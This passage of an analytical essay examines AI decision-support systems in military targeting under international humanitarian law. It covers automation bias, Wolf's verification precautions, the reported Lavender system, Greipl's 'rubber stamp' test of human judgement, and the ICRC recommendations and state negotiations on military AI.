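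The cadets' results point to the related risk that a reassuring label can influence future officers even when it is worthless. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be reasonable to trust a tested system more, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

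This matters for model cards, short documents in which developers describe a system's training data, intended uses, test results and known limits. If the developers of the tank recogniser wrote "tested by day, in clear weather" on its card, a legal adviser would have a concrete reason to object to using the system at night. Writing only "extensively tested" might do more harm than good. Even a good card is mainly useful during planning, because nobody will read it when a target is about to escape. The most important limits should therefore also appear on the screen, next to the output.

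Training is the safeguard with the most encouraging evidence, though that evidence is thin. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of both aircraft studies and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadet results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Experience alone may not be enough. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. If people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, as Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest, a short introductory course could increase that reliance. It would be better to have soldiers practise on cases in which the system is wrong, and to measure how many they catch.

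Zhou and Greipl also want users to have enough time to engage critically with an output. A headquarters could set a minimum review time or cap the number of targets per reviewer. It could also require reviewers to record their own assessment before they see the system's, as in the aircraft experiment. A minimum time works well for a fixed target such as a warehouse, but it may give a rocket launcher time to escape and fire on a town. Reviewers could also meet a 24-minute minimum by leaving the file open without reading it.

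Some restrictions don't depend on the user's attention. Zhou and Greipl propose limiting an AI DSS to clearly defined tasks or contexts, and they would ban such tools from nuclear command and control altogether. Systems that keep learning in use are a particular problem because a test covers only the version that was tested. A military could freeze the system during operations, collect the new data, and retrain and retest it before the next release, but the system would then adapt more slowly to an enemy who changes tactics often.

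Zhou and Greipl also suggest using AI to recognise protective emblems, such as a red cross on a roof, and to map how a city's infrastructure is connected. A false alarm from such a tool would usually cause delay rather than deaths. But a missed emblem could be fatal if planners took the absence of a warning as permission to attack.

### Precautions beyond the human operator

Most of these safeguards are meant to make one person at a screen more careful. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify targets applies much earlier too. In Wolf's account, a military first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, such as members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for finding them and the features that will count as evidence of membership. Next it classifies individuals, and finally it has to identify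 and locate the person it has classified. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, so Wolf concludes that attackers must take all feasible precautions at each one.

Wolf illustrates this with Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. According to a 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, Lavender rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target, and the operator checked only that the person was male. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when the target reached home. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf does not assume the report is accurate. Israel has argued that its forces verify targets within the wider targeting process, as they would without AI. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only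 seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

If so, the threshold matters even more than the operator. In Wolf's example, 99 per cent of people who match every feature in a profile are fighters, but only half of all fighters match every feature. Lowering the requirement to 90 per cent of the features flags more fighters and also more civilians. Whoever sets that threshold affects more lives than any single reviewer, and can do so months before the first strike.

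Wolf's first precaution is to establish what share of the people a system flags are civilians. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a method is so inaccurate that using it would amount to an indiscriminate attack, or how much a better set of features would help. If two in ten people flagged are civilians, halving the error spares one in ten, but if one in a hundred are civilians, halving it spares only one in two hundred. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed fighters, so the same improvement may be mandatory for the first system and optional for the second.

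An operator's check can add information that the software did not use. The reported check of a target's sex would be a weak example. If a system wrongly flags 100 people and 90 of them are men, a perfect check removes only the other ten. Wolf also discusses a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at some of the data and asks whether the proposed target looks right. This test falls well short of the legal assessment that Greipl expects from a human.

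Her approach and Wolf's mostly complement each other. Better features and a stricter threshold mean that fewer mistakes reach the reviewer, who then has more time for each case. Wolf's approach has the advantage of still protecting civilians when the reviewer is tired. But it depends on an error rate that is very hard to measure in a war, because somebody has to find out who the flagged people really were.

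### Proving a crime

Opacity can also make it harder to convict someone after an unlawful attack. Greipl's 2023 article covers a narrow version of this problem, the deliberate use of learning systems to commit international crimes. Article 30 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person who does not aim to cause a death can still meet this requirement if he knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court interprets as virtual certainty.

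In her first scenario, a soldier activates a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy soldier, who dies. Most scholars would see no difficulty, because someone who means to kill, such as a sniper taking a difficult shot, need not be sure of success. But some scholars think Article 30 requires near-certainty even then, so the soldier could argue that nobody can be nearly certain what such a weapon will do.

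In the second scenario, the weapon kills a different wounded soldier. A court might convict the attacker of attempting to kill the first man, but the second man's death raises a harder question. English and Italian law would generally transfer the intent to the actual victim. The prevailing German view would treat the killing as negligent, and the Statute does not cover negligence. Greipl thinks the German approach fits the Statute better, although it would leave nobody responsible for the death.

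One remedy Greipl considers is *dolus eventualis*, a standard in civil-law countries that covers people who foresee a risk and accept it. It would make it harder to avoid responsibility by blaming a system's unpredictability, and would encourage clear standards of care for developers and users. The court accepted this standard in an early decision but later rejected it, and Greipl recognises that judges cannot interpret the Statute broadly at the expense of the accused.

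Her scenarios involve weapons and people who want to commit a crime. With an AI DSS, the more likely defendant is a commander who wanted to hit fighters and relied on an inaccurate list. Suppose the commander had a test report showing that one in five people on the list was a civilian, and approved 100 strikes anyway. The report would prove that he knew the risk. He could be virtually certain that some of the 100 targets were civilians, though not that any particular one was. It is an open question whether judges would accept that certainty as knowledge under Article 30.

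## What the human decision-maker must still do

According to Zhou and Greipl, anyone who "plans, decides upon or launches an attack" because of an AI system's output, without actually assessing whether the attack is lawful, is acting as a human rubber stamp.

A person can fail this test even when the target is lawful. If an officer approves the strike on the warehouse because the screen shows 93 per cent, the officer hasn't verified the target as Article 57 requires, even if the building turns out to be full of shells. An officer who weighs everything available can pass the test and still be wrong about the target, because the legality of the decision depends on what people knew at the time.

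The ICRC restated the test in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which describes a rubber stamp as someone who relies "solely" on the output instead of considering all the information reasonably available. The ICRC also tells users to cross-check outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence, which is more than the single other source that Zhou and Greipl suggested. Without this instruction, a glance at a second screen would be enough to get round the word "solely".

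Neither text explains how an outsider could tell whether a person exercised judgement, so what follows is inferred from the rules. A signature is weak evidence, because an officer can sign without assessing the target. Written reasons that address the legal criteria would be better evidence. They would cover what the building contributes to the enemy's war effort, what advantage its destruction offers at the time, who is likely to be nearby, and what the officer did about any doubt. For example, a note might record that drone video showed men loading shells at two o'clock, and that the commander delayed the strike because a family was still in the flat next door. An entry that reads "System confidence 93%, approved" gives no sign that the officer did more than accept the system's output. The officer may use the system to reach a conclusion, but should be able to defend it without citing the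 score as the reason.

Written reasons are easier to fake than patterns over many decisions, and software that drafts a target file can draft the justification too. Suppose an audit finds that one in twenty people on a list is a civilian, and a reviewer claims to catch four in five of those errors. She should then reject about 4 per cent of the names. If her claim were true, the chance of her approving 200 names in a row would be about 1 in 3,500. The chance of her approving 40 in a row would be about one in five, so a run of that length would be weak evidence against her claim. An army can make this check only if it logs rejections as well as approvals and audits the list independently.

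Human Rights Watch argues that a party that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot excuse skipped precautions by saying that the method left its reviewer too little time. That seems right when the target is a warehouse, but it is less clear when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, because the enemy's actions also limit the time available.

### Greipl's objection to comparing people with machines

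In a June 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, Greipl rejects a question she says people often ask her, whether AI might be better than humans at complying with IHL. She objects that the question treats people and systems as separate competitors, divides people into those for and against AI, and assumes that software must meet a human standard. People research, program, operate and maintain these systems. Many of the problems that critics blame on the software also depend on the task, the surroundings, how long the system is deployed and how well the user can engage with its output.

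She also objects to words such as "learning", "memory" and "autonomy" because they suggest a mind. She argues that lawyers who say a system "complies with" IHL confuse calculating probabilities with reasoning about what one ought to do. If a program never flags a hospital as a target, its outputs are consistent with the rule protecting hospitals, but the program has not obeyed that rule. The wording matters because if a system can comply with the law, it can presumably also break it, and the commander starts to seem less responsible. The ICRC agrees that the duty to comply rests with the humans who use the system.

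A commander who can have either an analyst or a program count the people in a street still needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Greipl herself writes in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare* (2024) that AI can analyse civilian patterns of life more effectively than human analysts. Her two posts are compatible if her objection to such comparisons applies to legal judgement but not to tasks whose answers can be checked, though she states the objection more broadly.

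Her last objection is to the idea of "meaningful human control", which is central to the debate on autonomous weapons. She thinks it presupposes that people keep full agency over their technology. In her 2025 Articles of War post, she describes influence that runs both ways. Developers build their assumptions and priorities into a system, which then shapes what its users see and do, often without their noticing. She compares this to following directions from Google Maps. This two-way influence lasts from the decision to invest in the system to the evaluation after its use.

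For example, a ministry might buy software that ranks suspected fighters instead of software that tracks displaced families. An officer who opens the ranked list two years later may review every name on it with care, but it won't show her where displaced families are.

### The ideal decision-maker

Greipl's doctoral thesis, *Demystifying the Human in International Humanitarian Law*, is about the ideal that she thinks lies behind these debates. In her interview with the Geneva Graduate Institute, she calls it "the Human", capitalised to distinguish it from any actual officer. The Human is rational and autonomous, and uses technology as a mere tool. He is typically a man with a "gentlemanly masculinity", brave enough for combat but honourable and self-controlled. Her evidence is the stories and interpretive choices of IHL experts, which she analyses through critical posthumanism. This school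 of thought questions the supposedly universal rational man of the Enlightenment and rejects sharp oppositions such as that between reason and emotion.

Greipl thinks the ideal of a neutral, unemotional decision-maker helps the people who sell AI. Soldiers will always fall short of it because they get frightened and tired, while a program that never gets angry seems closer to it. Promoters can then promise to overcome human bias and treat each remaining weakness as an engineering problem. Her example is a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promised machine-learning systems able to "explain their rationale". As the systems improve, human judgement comes to seem less necessary. Greipl responds that the systems are not neutral, because people with interests and assumptions made them. She fears that legal reasoning will shift towards optimisation and speed without anyone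 noticing.

This explains well why claims of machine objectivity appeal to militaries, but it is less clear that the law itself contains the ideal of an unemotional decision-maker. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions, not to feel nothing. Greipl acknowledges that experts rarely make the assumption of a human decision-maker explicit, and the full analysis is in the embargoed thesis. The ideal also has some merit, because a soldier who has just lost a friend may want revenge, and the law has good reason to require restraint.

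Greipl wants to drop the argument over whether human emotions are "angelic" or "beastly" and study how people and systems affect each other. She does not defend revenge. She wants international humanitarian law to rest on faith in human moral capacities, because she worries that without it militaries will adopt technology that erodes people's skill at making decisions. She accepts that this may be an aspiration. Such faith does not help a commander decide which officer to trust with a target list.

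### Whether a legal adviser can use it

All this is hard to reconcile with the demand for human judgement. The rubber-stamp test requires separating the person's assessment from the system's output, which is difficult if the system has already shaped how the officer sees the target. Greipl's June 2024 post came out two months before the one with Zhou, so she did not simply change her mind.

The rule that a system's output must not replace human judgement is easier to reconcile with Greipl's account of mutual influence between person and system if the two answer different questions. The rule settles who must decide on the attack and answer for it, while her account describes how that person reaches a view. Similarly, a trial judge listens to persuasive lawyers and must still give her own ruling. On this reading, human judgement can be influenced, provided the person can notice the influence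 and resist it. This makes the test stricter, because an officer could fail it while sincerely believing that she had assessed the target, if she asked only the questions the screen suggested.

The later account is weak as a standard for a legal adviser, who needs to know whether a particular strike may go ahead. Describing the relationship between humans and AI as "distributed and dynamic" doesn't settle that. It could even make blame easier to shift, because the officer could blame the developer, and the developer could blame the ministry that wrote the contract.

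Her best reply is that attention to the earlier stages adds duties without removing the duty at the last stage. In the June 2024 post she endorses the March 2024 expert report's proposals to restrict systems to certain tasks and slow decisions at certain points. In 2025 she adds that time limits and similar safeguards may reduce the risks but are "unlikely to be sufficient". If the developers' definition of a threat includes an unusual walk, and the reviewer shares that assumption, someone has to correct the definition, because more time to review the file will not fix the error.

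A legal adviser could turn this into a checklist, though Greipl does not. Before a purchase, the adviser could ask who defined "threat" and which civilians are missing from the data. Before an operation, the adviser could ask what the system does not show its users. The rubber-stamp test then applies to the strike itself, and a later review should show whether the earlier answers were right. Only the rubber-stamp test gives something close to a yes-or-no answer. Greipl's approach is therefore more useful to the people who buy and set up these systems than to an officer deciding whether to strike.

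### Using AI to protect civilians

Most of the uses of AI that Greipl favours come well before or after a strike. In her March 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, which draws on her journal article about urban warfare, she regrets that governments have invested in faster and more precise targeting rather than in protecting civilians more broadly.

One proposal is to map how a city's hospitals, power plants and water sources depend on each other. Greipl points to Ukraine, where attacks on power plants cut off heat and hot water in many cities. Engineers can restore some plants within days or weeks but must rebuild others from scratch. A map would help planners count the knock-on harm that casualty estimates often omit. Making one fits the duty of constant care, which applies long before anyone picks a target. Staff who have the map would also find it hard to claim that a hospital's loss of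 water was unforeseeable. But an attacker could use the same map to choose the substation whose loss would make a city suffer most.

Planners could also use AI to study how civilians move within, into and out of a city, and so choose a safer time or route. During an operation, it might alert a commander to fleeing civilians or a change in the expected harm, which would help the commander meet the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. But tracking civilians requires surveillance, and an army could use the same data to calculate threat scores. A model of peacetime commuting would also fail once people started travelling at night to avoid shelling.

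Greipl suggests training soldiers in simulations that include a city's civilians as well as its buildings, with AI playing the enemy. But if the simulated civilians always run from gunfire, soldiers may learn to distrust real civilians who stay put. After the fighting, AI could help armies work out which protective measures succeeded and why, but only if they investigate deaths and keep honest records.

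Greipl cautions that each application requires weighing the risks against the benefits for civilians. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, is more sceptical in *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a statement to the UN Security Council. She recalls that promoters advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. She adds that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have not brought better outcomes for civilians. Her argument is a good reason to ask for results before believing that AI will protect civilians, although it does not show how these wars would have gone without the technology, and it applies less to a map of water pipes than to a targeting tool.

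Greipl's most unusual proposal, made in the 2025 Articles of War post, is to help people manage their emotions. She mentions research on non-invasive systems that make users more aware of their emotions and help them take ownership of them. Such a system might alert a drone operator that her pulse has been high for an hour and suggest handing over to a colleague. The pause could serve the duty of constant care. But this looks rather like the technological fix for human failings that Greipl warns against, and self-control is one of the virtues of the ideal she criticises. She would answer that the system assists people without replacing them. Much would still depend on how the system treats unease, because an officer who feels uneasy about a target may have noticed something, and a tool that calms her down could remove her reason to look again.

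### What the ICRC asks for and what states have accepted

The ICRC attached sixteen preliminary recommendations on AI DSS to its 2025 submission, and they are more practical than anything in Greipl's later posts. It recommends that users ask whether they need an AI tool before asking how to use it. The interface should show them how old the data is and how much weight each part carries. Armed forces should preserve "tactical patience", the practice of deliberately slowing down, and should suspend a system when a review finds a serious problem. For decisions on whom to detain, the ICRC wants detaining authorities to keep direct contact with detainees. The ICRC agrees with Greipl's conclusion about human judgement but keeps the term "human control", which she finds misleading.

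The ICRC asks for less on decision support than on autonomous weapons. In its June 2026 answers to common questions, it calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but offers only the recommendations for AI DSS. In October, the ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) again called for rules on autonomous weapons. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric used broader terms at the Security Council on 24 November. The full title of her statement, the ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), demands human control over the fighting whatever the technology, wording wide enough to include decision support.

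States have adopted no treaty rules specifically for AI DSS, although existing IHL applies to their use. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold talks on military AI. Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that voted against, and Iran abstained, according to the UN record. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026 and had to produce a written factual summary, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented at a separate summit in Spain signed its recommendations.

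Human Rights Watch considers such commitments too abstract. It wants an immediate moratorium on using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states put safeguards in place. Greipl allows AI output to inform a decision, so whether she disagrees with Human Rights Watch depends on how heavily a decision-maker can rely on that output before it becomes the "basis" for the decision.

Autonomous weapons have no treaty of their own yet either. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. If states eventually restrict these weapons but not decision support, a military could avoid the restrictions by having a person approve every output. The ICRC does not count a system with a human decision-maker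 as an autonomous weapon. Lawyers would then need the rubber-stamp test to establish whether there was one.
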